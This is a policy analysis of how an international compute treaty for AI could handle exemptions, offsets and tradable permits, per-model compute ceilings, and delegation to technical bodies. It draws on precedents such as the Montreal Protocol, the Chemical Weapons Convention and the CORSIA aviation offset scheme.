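Farmers used methyl bromide, a toxic gas, to kill pests in the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. The gas damages the ozone layer, so developed countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to phase it out by 2005, except for "critical uses".

A use counts as critical only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt the market and growers have no feasible alternative. The government that wants the exemption must also show that users are keeping their emissions low, that existing stocks can't meet the need and that somebody is working on alternatives. The protocol's expert advisers examine each request and may recommend a smaller amount. The parties then authorise a tonnage for a given year, and a country that wants an exemption for the next year has to apply again.

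The United States was the largest user. The parties authorised these amounts for its critical uses:

| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 2011 | 2,055 |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 2012 | 1,023 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 2013 | 562 |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 2014 | 442 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 2015 | 377 |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 2016 | 235 |

At first the exemption nearly cancelled the ban on methyl bromide. In 2003 and 2004, the protocol limited each developed country to 30% of its 1991 consumption. The ban took effect in 2005, but the parties let American growers use about 37% of the 1991 amount that year. Up to 30% of the 1991 amount could come from new production and the rest from stocks, so the ban's first year required no further cut in American production.

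After that, the authorised amount fell every year, by an average of 29%, and the United States requested nothing for 2017. The system, which would have looked like a loophole in 2005, looked more like a slow phase-out by 2016. Better alternatives explain part of the fall, but the annual applications gave growers a reason to look for them. They also let the specialists ask repeatedly why a grower in one region still needed a gas that a competitor elsewhere had stopped using.

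The protocol has a second exemption for methyl bromide, which has gone very differently. Exporters fumigate grain, timber and other goods with the gas so that pests don't travel with them. The protocol exempts this quarantine and pre-shipment use without a limit, and nobody has to apply each year. Worldwide use under the exemption has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year since the late 1990s. Some of this use is hard to avoid, because importing countries may insist on the treatment. But the protocol's specialists have estimated that available alternatives could replace roughly a third of it, so need alone doesn't explain why the use has lasted.

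### Chemicals for law enforcement

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets states keep toxic chemicals for certain purposes, including "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Police may therefore use tear gas, though soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. The types and quantities a state holds must suit the permitted purpose. States must declare which riot control agents they hold, but not how much of each.

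The Chemical Weapons Convention defines riot control agents as chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. It permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement but doesn't define the term, and governments disagreed over whether police could use stronger chemicals that act on the brain. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. Russia treated the operation as law enforcement, and no other member of the convention brought a formal case against it.

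The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 19 years to settle even part of the question of what its law-enforcement exemption allows. In December 2021 they decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the exemption. Russia voted against. The decision interprets the treaty without amending it, so it needed no ratification, but a government that voted against it can still claim that the exemption allows such use. The decision also covers only aerosols, which leaves open whether the same drugs may be used in a dart.

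### Exclusions already written into AI rules

Negotiators of AI rules have so far exempted military and security work in broad terms. Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes matters of national defence entirely. A party is "not required" to apply the convention to AI activities that protect national security, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights, and its own democratic institutions. The article also exempts research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

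Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. If a company sells the same system to banks and to an army, the Act covers it. A separate version built only for the army is exempt unless somebody later uses it for ordinary policing.

These exclusions don't clearly show what AI negotiators wanted, because both organisations had limited powers to begin with. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute keeps national defence out of its work, and the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states. The EU's lawmakers may still have excluded more than they had to, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure serves national security. States negotiating a new compute treaty could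 choose its scope without either limit.

Both exclusions are also looser than paragraph 14, since neither AI instrument asks a government to report what it has exempted.

### What separates the exemptions that shrank

| Exemption | Limit on the amount | What it takes to narrow it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide for critical uses | Set each year | Nothing: it ends unless the country applies again | American amount down from 9,553 tonnes to zero in 12 years |
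| Methyl bromide for quarantine | None | A decision by the parties | Still about 10,000 tonnes a year |
| Small nuclear holdings | Fixed | Each country's consent to the new text | Old version down from 76 countries to 15 in 19 years |
| Law-enforcement chemicals | Must suit the purpose | A vote by the members | One use ruled out after 19 years |
| Naval nuclear fuel | None | Stricter terms in each arrangement | Three applicants and no arrangement yet |
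| UN-authorised military operations | None | A decision by the climate parties | Still outside national totals |
| Military and security uses of AI | None | An amendment | Too recent to judge |

The exemptions differ most clearly in who has to act. An American strawberry grower lost the exemption unless the government applied again and persuaded the other parties. Those who want less quarantine fumigation have to persuade everyone else. The small quantities protocols fall in between, since the IAEA's board could stop offering new countries the old terms but had to wait for existing holders to give them up.

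Seven exemptions can't prove that expiry dates work, partly because governments may accept yearly renewal mainly when they already expect to stop needing an exemption, and no government expects to stop needing an army. Comparing the two uses of methyl bromide is more informative because the chemical and the treaty are the same, though growers and exporters had different alternatives. None of the military exemptions in the table has narrowed so far.

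### Did exemptions bring states in?

The usual defence of exemptions is that a treaty that has gaps but binds many states does more good than a complete one they refuse to join. Judging this defence requires guessing what those states would have done without the exemption.

The Kyoto Protocol is the clearest case of an exemption failing to secure ratification. The Pentagon wanted protection for military operations, and American negotiators obtained the decision on multilateral operations, but the United States never ratified the protocol. The main obstacle was opposition in the Senate to the broader terms. In July 1997, months before Kyoto, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set targets for the United States without new commitments for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The concession addressed neither objection,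 and it remained in force for the other countries after the United States abandoned the protocol.

The defence is stronger for the small quantities protocols. Countries with no reactors had little reason to accept the full paperwork, and the lighter version made it easier for them to sign safeguards agreements. But the IAEA could have asked for a short initial report from the start. When it began to require one after 2005, no country is known to have left the NPT in response. The exemption may well have won participation, but waiving the initial report, which did the damage, seems to have been unnecessary.

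Paragraph 14 is harder to judge. Some industrial countries without nuclear weapons, such as Italy and West Germany, ratified the NPT only in 1975, and keeping naval propulsion open may have made that easier, but other forces were probably stronger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. The clause caused almost no problems for fifty years, and many of the countries now dealing with its consequences had no part in the original bargain.

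Treaties can also attract members by offering them technical help. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, find that the IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and that the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, supports peaceful chemistry. Such help can appeal to a country that wants the technology, but it is less likely to persuade a military power that already has it and wants to keep its work secret.

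The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024, along with the EU and several other countries. All three are outside the EU and have large intelligence services, so the freedom to leave out national security probably made signing easier. But signing doesn't bind a country to the convention's duties, and the United States is not known to have ratified it, so the exemption's full effect isn't yet clear.

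## Could a compute limit be met by offsets or traded permits?

Offsets and tradable permits keep a limit in place but let those who exceed their share pay someone else to use less. Both ideas come from climate policy, where it makes little difference who cuts emissions because a tonne of CO2 does the same harm wherever it enters the air. With compute, it matters who cuts back, because one enormous training run can produce a model that many smaller runs can't. Permits could help limit the world's total training compute, but a treaty would also need a cap on the compute used to train each model, which nobody could exceed by buying permits or offsets.

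### How airlines offset their emissions

The best-known offset scheme in an international body is CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, which ICAO's members adopted in 2016. When airlines' combined emissions exceed a baseline, they must pay for reductions elsewhere equal to the excess, but the scheme doesn't limit how much they emit.

For CORSIA's first three years, the baseline was the full amount of 2019 emissions on the covered routes. The pandemic kept emissions below that level, so no airline had to offset anything, according to ICAO's *Technical Assessments in Support of the 2025 CORSIA Periodic Review*. From 2024 to 2035 the baseline is 85% of the 2019 amount, according to ICAO's *Resolution A42-22*.

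Each year ICAO calculates a "sector's growth factor":

growth factor = (this year's covered emissions − baseline) ÷ this year's covered emissions

Each airline multiplies its own covered emissions by this factor. Suppose the baseline is 85 million tonnes and airlines emit 95 million. The factor is 10/95, or about 10.5%, so an airline that emitted 9.5 million tonnes must offset 1 million. Because the excess is divided by this year's emissions, the airlines' shares add up to exactly 10 million tonnes. Dividing it by the baseline would give 10/85 and make them offset about 11.2 million.

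The actual factor for 2024 was 15.4%. Covered emissions were 361.2 million tonnes against a baseline of 305.5 million, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Annual Sector’s Growth Factor (SGF)* (2025). Emissions on those routes were almost the same as in 2019, so nearly the whole obligation came from the 15% cut in the baseline.

ICAO explains that every airline uses the same factor, so an airline that has cut its emissions must still buy offsets while the industry as a whole exceeds the baseline. This gives airlines little reason to fly more efficiently. In the example, a small airline that emits one tonne less by burning less fuel saves about a tenth of a credit, worth roughly $1.30 at recent prices. If it saves the same tonne by using an approved cleaner fuel, it can deduct the whole tonne from its obligation. From 2033, 15% of each airline's obligation will depend on its own growth in emissions.

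### Who has to offset

CORSIA covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part. A flight from France to a country outside the scheme is exempt, even on a French airline, while every airline flying between two participating countries has to offset. Airlines on the same route therefore compete under the same rules. Participation has grown from 88 countries in 2021 to 130 in 2026.

From 2027, joining is mandatory for countries that had more than 0.5% of international air traffic in 2018, and for the group of countries that together accounted for 90% of it. Least developed countries, small island developing states and landlocked developing countries remain exempt unless they volunteer. The scheme also leaves out airlines that emit less than 10,000 tonnes a year, very small aircraft, and humanitarian, medical and firefighting flights. New airlines get up to three years before they have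 to offset.

Nobody has to offset the emissions from exempt flights, so CORSIA alone cannot meet ICAO's goal of keeping net emissions level, even if every credit is sound. Environmental groups estimated in Transport & Environment's *Can this ICAO Assembly deliver on its promises for green aviation?* (2025) that the scheme would offset 26% of EU aviation's CO2 by 2035. Most of the other emissions are below the baseline or on exempt routes, and the scheme was never meant to offset them.

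ICAO wants CORSIA to be the only global scheme of its kind, so that airlines don't pay twice for the same tonne of emissions. Centre for Aviation's *IATA* (2026) reports that ICAO has warned that an EU proposal to extend its carbon market to more flights from 2029 could undermine the scheme. The old dispute over who may regulate foreign flights is therefore likely to return.

### A shortage of credits

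An airline meets its obligation by buying credits and cancelling them, which permanently removes them from the market. Each credit represents a tonne of CO2 that a project's developer claims to have kept out of the air or removed from it. Typical projects give households cleaner cooking stoves or protect forests.

ICAO's members set up two checks to try to keep out bad credits. A technical advisory body examines the programmes that issue credits, and in 2026 it approved only 4 of 26 applications, according to Interfax's *Совет ICAO предложил доработать заявку РФ на аккредитацию в системе CORSIA* (2026). The country that hosts a project must also authorise the sale and adjust its own climate accounts, so that it and the airline don't both claim the same reduction.

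These checks have left airlines short of credits. GreenAir News (2025) reported that in mid-September 2025 Guyana was the only country to have issued eligible credits. By August 2026 host countries had authorised about 72 million, but at the end of October only about 43 million carried the tag that makes them usable. IATA, the airlines' trade association, expects airlines to need 169.5 to 214.8 million credits for 2024 to 2026, according to Centre for Aviation's *IATA reports offsetting demand of up to 214m tonnes of CO2* (2026).

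Airlines have until the end of January 2028 to hand over their credits for those three years. The Reuters report *First global airline emissions scheme faces 'a litmus test'* (2026) found that only 11 countries could supply any. Brazil, which could be a major seller because of its rainforest, hadn't begun to authorise projects. Some developing countries are reluctant to sell reductions they may need for their own climate targets. Credits cost about $12 to $13 each, but the consultancy Roland Berger estimated that at $20 to $50 each, the total bill would be $3.6 to $9 billion, or 5% to 12% of the industry's projected profits for 2026.

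Ten years after ICAO adopted CORSIA, airlines have yet to reach the first deadline for handing over credits. Compliance will depend on what governments do to airlines that miss it. Britain has proposed a penalty of £100 a tonne, about ten times the current price of a credit, while other countries are still writing their rules. In its resolution, ICAO also asks its governing council to decide when to protect airlines from "inappropriate economic burden". The council could use this to relax the obligation if credits stay scarce.

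### How many credits are real?

A carbon credit is only as reliable as the estimate of what would have happened without it. If a company would have built a wind farm anyway, paying it for the reduction does not lower emissions. An airline that buys the credit still emits its tonne, so total emissions are higher than recorded.

Benedict Probst and colleagues published the broadest test of these guesses in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024). They combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, whose credits covered almost a billion tonnes of CO2, about a fifth of all the credits issued up to then. The studies compared what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the projects. Less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions.

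| Type of project | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Cleaner cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No statistically significant reduction |
| Better forest management in the United States | No statistically significant reduction |

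If the airlines in the earlier example bought 10 million credits of this average quality, they would achieve at most 1.6 million tonnes of real reductions. Net emissions would be at least 93.4 million tonnes, although the accounts would show 85 million.

Projects that destroyed HFC-23 did best in this comparison, but they are also the best-known case of abuse. Factories create this gas as a by-product when they make a common refrigerant. It is such a powerful greenhouse gas that destroying one tonne earned about 11,700 credits under the UN's rules at the time. Those credits were worth far more than it cost to burn the gas, so a factory could profit from producing the waste and then destroying it.

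In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015), Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compared how much waste gas plants generated before and after their operators could earn credits for producing more of it. Every Russian project of this kind under the Kyoto Protocol raised its waste generation to unprecedented levels. The plants did destroy the gas, which helps explain the relatively high score in Probst's comparison, but they would not have produced some of it without the credits.

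CORSIA's credits may be better than these older ones. An executive at the trading house Trafigura told Reuters that only about 5% of past credits qualify for mandatory schemes such as CORSIA. No comparable study of CORSIA's own credits is known. Taylor's *Progress stalls on cutting carbon* reports that 84% of a group of credits involving Guyana didn't represent real reductions, but it names no study, so this adds little. Still, Probst's results for stoves and forests are a reason for caution, since CORSIA relies on credits from both. Stricter checks should improve the credits but also make them scarcer, which gives airlines a reason to ask for weaker checks.

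### Why compute offsets would be hard to trust

There is no known developed proposal for compute offsets, but paying another country to leave its chips idle could go wrong in obvious ways.

Suppose the seller has 5,000 H100s. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, they could perform about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. The seller normally uses them 60% of the time and promises to leave them idle for the other 40%, which amounts to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors confirm that the chips are idle for those hours. The buyer then performs an extra 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the world total rises by that amount because the seller would have left the chips idle anyway.

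Inspectors can count chips and hours, but they can't observe what the seller would have done without the payment, so better measurement wouldn't solve this problem. They would have to rely on the seller's past compute use or its plans. A seller that expected to be paid could run pointless jobs for a year to inflate its past use, much as the Russian plants produced extra waste gas, or announce a large training run it never intended to start.

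Compute also moves easily. If a data centre turns away a customer to sell an offset, the customer can rent chips somewhere else. A treaty could require credits to account for this displacement, but the amount would again be a guess. If the treaty copied CORSIA's route rule and covered training only where the developer's country and the data centre's country both took part, companies could escape it by renting chips in any country outside the treaty.

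If the seller also has a binding limit, most of the guesswork disappears, because it sells part of its own allowance and must use less itself. Economists call this cap-and-trade. The alternative is a credit programme, in which anyone below a baseline earns credits. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) point out in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that total emissions can still rise under such a programme, because newcomers can keep creating more credits. Cap-and-trade is therefore the more promising model for compute.

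### Permits for risky training runs

Christoph's proposal in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an opinion article for the World Economic Forum, is the closest to a compute treaty. A regulator would use compute and signs of a model's abilities to decide which training runs were "high-stakes". It would cap the total compute for such runs in a given period, and developers would need tradable permits for their share.

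The number of permits a developer needs for each unit of compute would depend on its risk, as judged by an independent evaluation. A developer with strong safeguards might need half a permit per unit, while one with weak safeguards might need two. These figures are illustrative, since Christoph gives none. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and income from permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

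Christoph cites the EU's carbon market as a precedent. It began in 2005 with too many permits, and their price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions in the covered industries have fallen by roughly 47%, though some of that fall came from subsidies for renewable energy and from economic slumps. A compute cap set above what developers would use anyway would likewise make permits worthless and restrain nobody.

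Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, that developers may split their work to stay below a threshold, and that monitoring could become government surveillance. He calls these design problems rather than reasons to give up. But his article doesn't give a figure for the cap, a rule for dividing permits between countries, or a limit on a single run.

### Permits for inference

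Bornstein and Bedi also propose cap-and-trade, but their aim is to make AI companies waste less computing power, so that emissions fall and universities and small firms can compete. Their scheme covers only inference, so it would leave even the largest training run unrestricted. They think a general cap on the compute used to develop AI would be harsh and unrealistic and would damage research.

Companies would receive power allowances free, according to this formula:

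allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP a company performs, and the benchmark is the amount of power an efficient company uses for each FLOP. The assistance factor lets the regulator favour or penalise particular companies, for example according to how clean their electricity is. A company that uses less power than the benchmark can sell or save its leftover allowances. Bornstein and Bedi want the allowances to be free because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to buy them.

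Despite its name, this formula doesn't fix a total. If every company doubles its output and the benchmark stays the same, allowances double too. A company that needs 20% less power than the benchmark can perform 25% more FLOP with its allowance. The system rewards efficiency, which may be good for the climate, but a treaty meant to limit FLOP would need a fixed number of permits.

Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would use fewer FLOP if permits had a price. In their model, a company gains less from each additional FLOP and pays a constant cost, *a*, for each one. If permits have a price, *b*, the company acts as though each FLOP costs *a* + *b*, since it could have sold the permit instead. They set *a* to 0.01. If *b* is also 0.01 and *k*, which describes how fast the benefits diminish, is 1, the company's best choice falls from 10 units of compute to about 7.1.

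The proof assumes permits have a price above zero. If the regulator hands out too many, the price falls to zero and the company goes back to 10 units. The model also covers only one year. Over several years, a company might use extra compute now to raise its recorded output and get more free allowances later.

### Why a FLOP is unlike a tonne of CO2

A buyer who combines ten compute permits may create a danger that didn't exist while ten companies held them. Ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP produce ten models of roughly similar ability, while one run of 10^27 will probably produce a more capable model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes performance as rising with training compute, "with occasional surprising leaps". Carbon emissions are different, because ten power stations that each emit a million tonnes of CO2 warm the planet about as much as one that emits ten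 million.

Ten smaller models from ten developers could still be worse than one large model in some respects, because thieves would have ten sets of parameters to steal and some of the developers may be careless. Which is worse depends on the danger a treaty is meant to prevent. If that danger is the sudden appearance of an extremely capable system, which worries Scher and colleagues most, the size of the largest training run matters more than the total compute.

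Trading permits can increase the size of the largest training run without exceeding the cap on total compute. Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP and two developers each have permits for 5 × 10^26. Without trading, neither can train a model with more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If one sells all its permits to the other, the buyer can use the full 10^27 FLOP in a single run.

Developers would have a strong reason to make this trade, because the company with the best model can attract many of its competitors' customers. Saving permits has the same effect without a sale. If each developer receives the same number of permits every year and can keep unused ones, it can skip one year's training and do a run of 10^27 FLOP the next year.

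A separate problem is that a risk multiplier below one raises the real total above the nominal cap. The compute a developer may use equals its permits divided by its multiplier, so at a multiplier of 0.5, permits for 5 × 10^26 FLOP allow 10^27. If the other developer holds the same number of permits and has a multiplier of 1, the two can use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP under a nominal cap of 10^27.

Trading makes this worse. Each permit allows twice as much computation for the developer with the lower multiplier, so that developer can afford to pay more for it. If it buys all the permits, it can use 2 × 10^27 FLOP, possibly in a single run four times the size of the largest run possible at the start.

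| Rules for the two developers | Most compute in total (FLOP) | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| No trading, both multipliers 1 | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Trading, both multipliers 1 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| No trading, one multiplier of 0.5 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Trading, one multiplier of 0.5 | 2 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Trading, one multiplier of 0.5, limit of 5 × 10^26 per model | 2 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
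| Trading, no multiplier below 1, limit of 5 × 10^26 per model | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |

Christoph might reply that safer developers should be allowed more compute because the cap is meant to limit risk. That is reasonable if the evaluations are accurate, but a regulator would have to set the multiplier before training, when it could examine the developer's safeguards but not the finished model. Christoph compares the multipliers to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those rules treated many mortgage securities as very safe because of their high credit ratings, which turned out to be wrong.

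### What permits would do well

Tradable permits can cost the industry less than a fixed quota for each developer. Suppose giving up a training run would cost one company $1 billion and another $200 million. A regulator is unlikely to know these figures, but if the companies can trade, the second can sell its permits to the first for $500 million. Both are then better off, and the total compute allowed stays the same. A treaty that costs the industry less might also meet less resistance.

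Selling permits could also raise a lot of money. At $2 an hour for an H100, running at Meta's speed, 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion. If permits sold for as much as the computation itself, auctioning the whole cap would raise another $1.4 billion. Much of it could go to countries with little compute, which otherwise have few reasons to help enforce the limit. Christoph's plans for the revenue conflict with Bornstein and Bedi's advice to give permits away. Bornstein and Bedi worry about companies moving abroad, but this would be less of a concern under a treaty that covered most of the world's chips.

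The incentive for safety could be substantial. At the same permit price, a developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about $700 million of permits. Halving its multiplier would save it $350 million, enough to pay for a great deal of safety work. The saving would also give the developer a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator, so the regulator rather than the developer should choose and pay the evaluators.

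A permit market might work poorly because it would have few participants. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas the EU's carbon market covers thousands of factories and power stations. A rich company could buy permits just to keep them from a rival. Governments might also forbid sales to foreign competitors, and the US government seems very unlikely to let an American laboratory sell its permits to a Chinese one. Trading might then happen only within each country, where it would still lower costs but do little to help the US and Chinese governments agree.

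Governments would also have to divide the permits. Basing shares on past use would preserve America's lead, while equal shares per person would give India far more than it now uses and make American companies pay for most of theirs. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave Russia and Ukraine targets based on their 1990 emissions, although their industries had since collapsed. Both countries therefore had large surpluses to sell, despite having done little to cut emissions. A generous share can persuade a reluctant government to join, but it weakens the cap if that government sells permits it would never have used.

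### Trading under a limit for each model

The obvious fix is to combine tradable permits with a compute ceiling on each model that trading can't raise. No known published proposal does this. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues against building superintelligence, calls for a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network, along with a rate limit, but doesn't include trading.

The United States uses both tradable permits and local rules to limit air pollution. Since 1995 its power stations have traded permits for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain across large regions and also harms people living nearby. The permits control the national total, but a power station must still meet local air-quality rules however many permits it holds, so that too much of the pollution doesn't end up in one place.

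A compute ceiling would have to apply to each model rather than each training run, so that a developer couldn't split its training into several runs that each stayed under the ceiling. The regulator would add up all the computation that went into a model, using the same accounting rules that a treaty without trading would need. It could also keep the multipliers from raising the total by never setting one below 1. Careless developers would need extra permits, and careful ones would avoid that expense.

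A softer version would make large runs progressively more expensive. For instance, a developer might need one permit for each FLOP up to 5 × 10^26 and three for each FLOP beyond that. If it bought every permit under a total cap of 10^27 permits, its largest possible run would be about 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP. This would suit governments that wanted to discourage very large runs without deciding exactly what size is unacceptable, but not those that thought a single run above some threshold could be catastrophic.

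Both limits would have to fall as algorithms improved. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a ceiling of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^26 after one year to hold model capability constant. Developers who had paid for long-lasting permits would object or ask for compensation. Permits that expire each year would make the cuts easier and stop developers from saving up permits for one very large run.

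Once each model has its own compute ceiling, trading permits is safer but less important. Trading can still reduce the cost of limiting total compute, which matters if governments want to slow AI development overall or limit its electricity use. If their main concern is a single dangerous model, the ceiling provides most of the protection, and they could leave out the permit market.

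## Which parts of compute governance could be left to technical or sectoral bodies?

A compute treaty could probably leave much of its technical work, such as writing standards, counting operations and testing models, to specialist bodies. Setting the compute limit, deciding that a state has broken it and ordering a halt are political choices, and no existing technical body has both the authority and the membership to make them. Technical work and political choices are hard to separate because a technical method often includes a political decision that is easy to miss.

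### What states gain and lose by delegating

Political scientists describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, who grants authority, and an agent, who uses it on the principal's behalf. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) adds that the principal must be able to take the authority back. States that delegate gain expertise and negotiate less. Delegating can also make their promises more credible, according to research surveyed by Awad and Riquelme (2024). For instance, a government that lets an outside body count its FLOP can't easily change the counting method when its own laboratories approach the limit.

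States lose some control when they delegate to an agent such as a standards committee. The agent may do too little work, which Hawkins and colleagues call shirking. For example, the committee might never finish a method for counting compute. The agent may also steer policy towards its own preferences, which they call slippage. Committee members might write a lenient counting method because they prefer loose limits. States can monitor and punish their agents, but this takes money and effort.

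Kyoto's instruction to work through ICAO doesn't quite fit this definition. ICAO got its authority over aviation from the Chicago Convention, so Kyoto's members couldn't take that authority back when ICAO did little. A compute treaty that relied on ISO would have the same problem. Its members couldn't order ISO to write a better standard, though they could stop using the existing one.

*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes delegation from pooling, in which states decide collectively and may give up their individual vetoes. Parties to the ozone treaty, for example, delegate research to expert panels and pool their decisions when they tighten a schedule by a two-thirds vote.

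Governments that want different things are less likely to delegate, according to Hawkins and colleagues, especially if the voting rules don't reflect their relative power. In Awad and Riquelme's formal model, states delegate only if their aims are sufficiently aligned and they are fairly sure of each other's preferences. The United States and China are far from meeting those conditions on how much compute to allow, but they may be much closer on how to count it.

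Organisations can also defer to one another. Pratt (2018), in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, defines deference as accepting another organisation's exercise of authority, and argues that it can prevent organisations' rules from conflicting and divide work between them. The WTO defers to Codex when it treats national food rules that match Codex standards as lawful.

### Nine policy areas

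Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, assessed nine policy areas against four reasons for governments to act together:

- **Cross-border externalities:** AI permitted in one country causes harm in another.
- **Regulatory arbitrage:** companies move to avoid strict rules.
- **Uneven governance capacity:** some governments are less able to regulate AI than others.
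- **Interoperability:** incompatible national rules divide markets or weaken safety measures.

They found strong benefits from international governance in five areas: oversight of compute providers, evaluation of models, monitoring of incidents, risk management, and content provenance (showing where a text or image came from). They found lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution, data privacy, the origins of training data, and reducing bias. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner organisations, concludes that governments should handle those four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

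All four reasons could apply to compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power. A customer can rent chips in another country and switch providers if one asks too many questions. Many governments would struggle to audit a large cloud company, and providers that operate in several countries would benefit from a single reporting format. Providers can record who uses how much compute, check customers' claims and cut off service, although customers will worry about confidentiality.

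The lower rating for chip distribution is surprising, because most of the treaty drafts depend on controlling chips. One possible explanation is that a few exporting countries can restrict chips without a wider agreement, as the United States does. A treaty with a compute cap would still need to track chips, because its register would be useless otherwise. Dennis and colleagues asked which subjects merit international cooperation in general, not what a particular treaty can leave out.

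Cooperation also has costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists long negotiations, less room for countries to experiment with different rules, and limits on national sovereignty. These costs are a reason to delegate narrow tasks rather than create an agency for everything to do with AI.

### One AI body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other treaties to compare a central AI organisation with a network of separate ones. A central body would have more power. The WTO, for example, is powerful enough that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A central body would also avoid duplicated work and make it easier for small countries and campaign groups to take part, since they can't afford to send people to every separate organisation's meetings.

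A central body may be slow to create and hard to change. In trade talks, for example, 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, while the round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. A central body also concentrates the risk of failure, and lobbyists need to influence only one organisation. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it might block better efforts.

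Having many bodies encourages forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever organisation suits them. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most successful forum shopping. In one case, developed countries moved intellectual property out of the UN's trade and development body, first to a specialised agency and later to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. But forum shopping can also break a deadlock, as it did when supporters of a landmine ban negotiated it outside the usual disarmament talks.

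The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Klein and Patrick, argues for a "regime complex", a group of overlapping institutions with none in charge. AI, like electricity, affects almost everything, so they would have aviation experts handle AI in aircraft and health experts handle it in medicine. Different groups of countries could also cooperate on different subjects. They acknowledge that this can leave gaps, and that a club of Western countries could prompt rivals to form their own. The World AI Cooperation Organization could become one such rival club. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also favors a distributed system, in which poorer countries would have wider access to standards bodies.

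Much of this dispute is about AI as a whole, and a compute treaty would be narrower. The comparison with electricity is a good reason not to ask one agency to regulate every use of AI, but it is little help in deciding who should count chips in large data centres. Cihon and colleagues name large-scale computing as one subject that a central body could cover, and point out that regulating it would affect almost every use of AI. The stronger design for a compute limit is therefore a small central body that keeps the main decisions and buys in or borrows technical work.

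### Seven tasks and the bodies that might take them

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) distinguishes eight types of authority that states can grant, and warns that a theory about one type may not hold for another. Five of these types cover most of what a compute treaty would need.

| Task | Type of authority | Technical part | Political part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring FLOP | Regulatory | How to count operations | Which work counts |
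| Defining controlled chips | Regulatory | How to measure a chip's performance | Where to draw the line |
| Evaluating models | Research and advice | Running tests | How much risk is acceptable |
| Setting thresholds | Regulatory or legislative | Estimating how fast algorithms improve | The limit itself |
| Inspecting sites | Monitoring | Counting chips and checking records | How much access to allow |
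| Judging violations | Adjudicative | Establishing the facts | The verdict, if the facts are disputed |
| Ordering a halt | Enforcement | Shutting down the chips | Whether to do it |

Existing organisations could take on parts of this work:

| Body | Mandate | Members | Speed | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Voluntary technical standards | National standards bodies, about 170 in ISO, including the American and Chinese ones | Often about three years per standard | None needed for their work |
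| ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency | Telecommunications, including standards | Almost all states, with companies taking part | Months to years | Little |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Comparing ways to test AI | Nine countries and the EU at its launch, without China | Fast for joint tests | Some institutes, by agreement with developers |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group | Lists of arms and civilian goods with military uses | 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China | Yearly updates, by consensus | Members share some export data in confidence |
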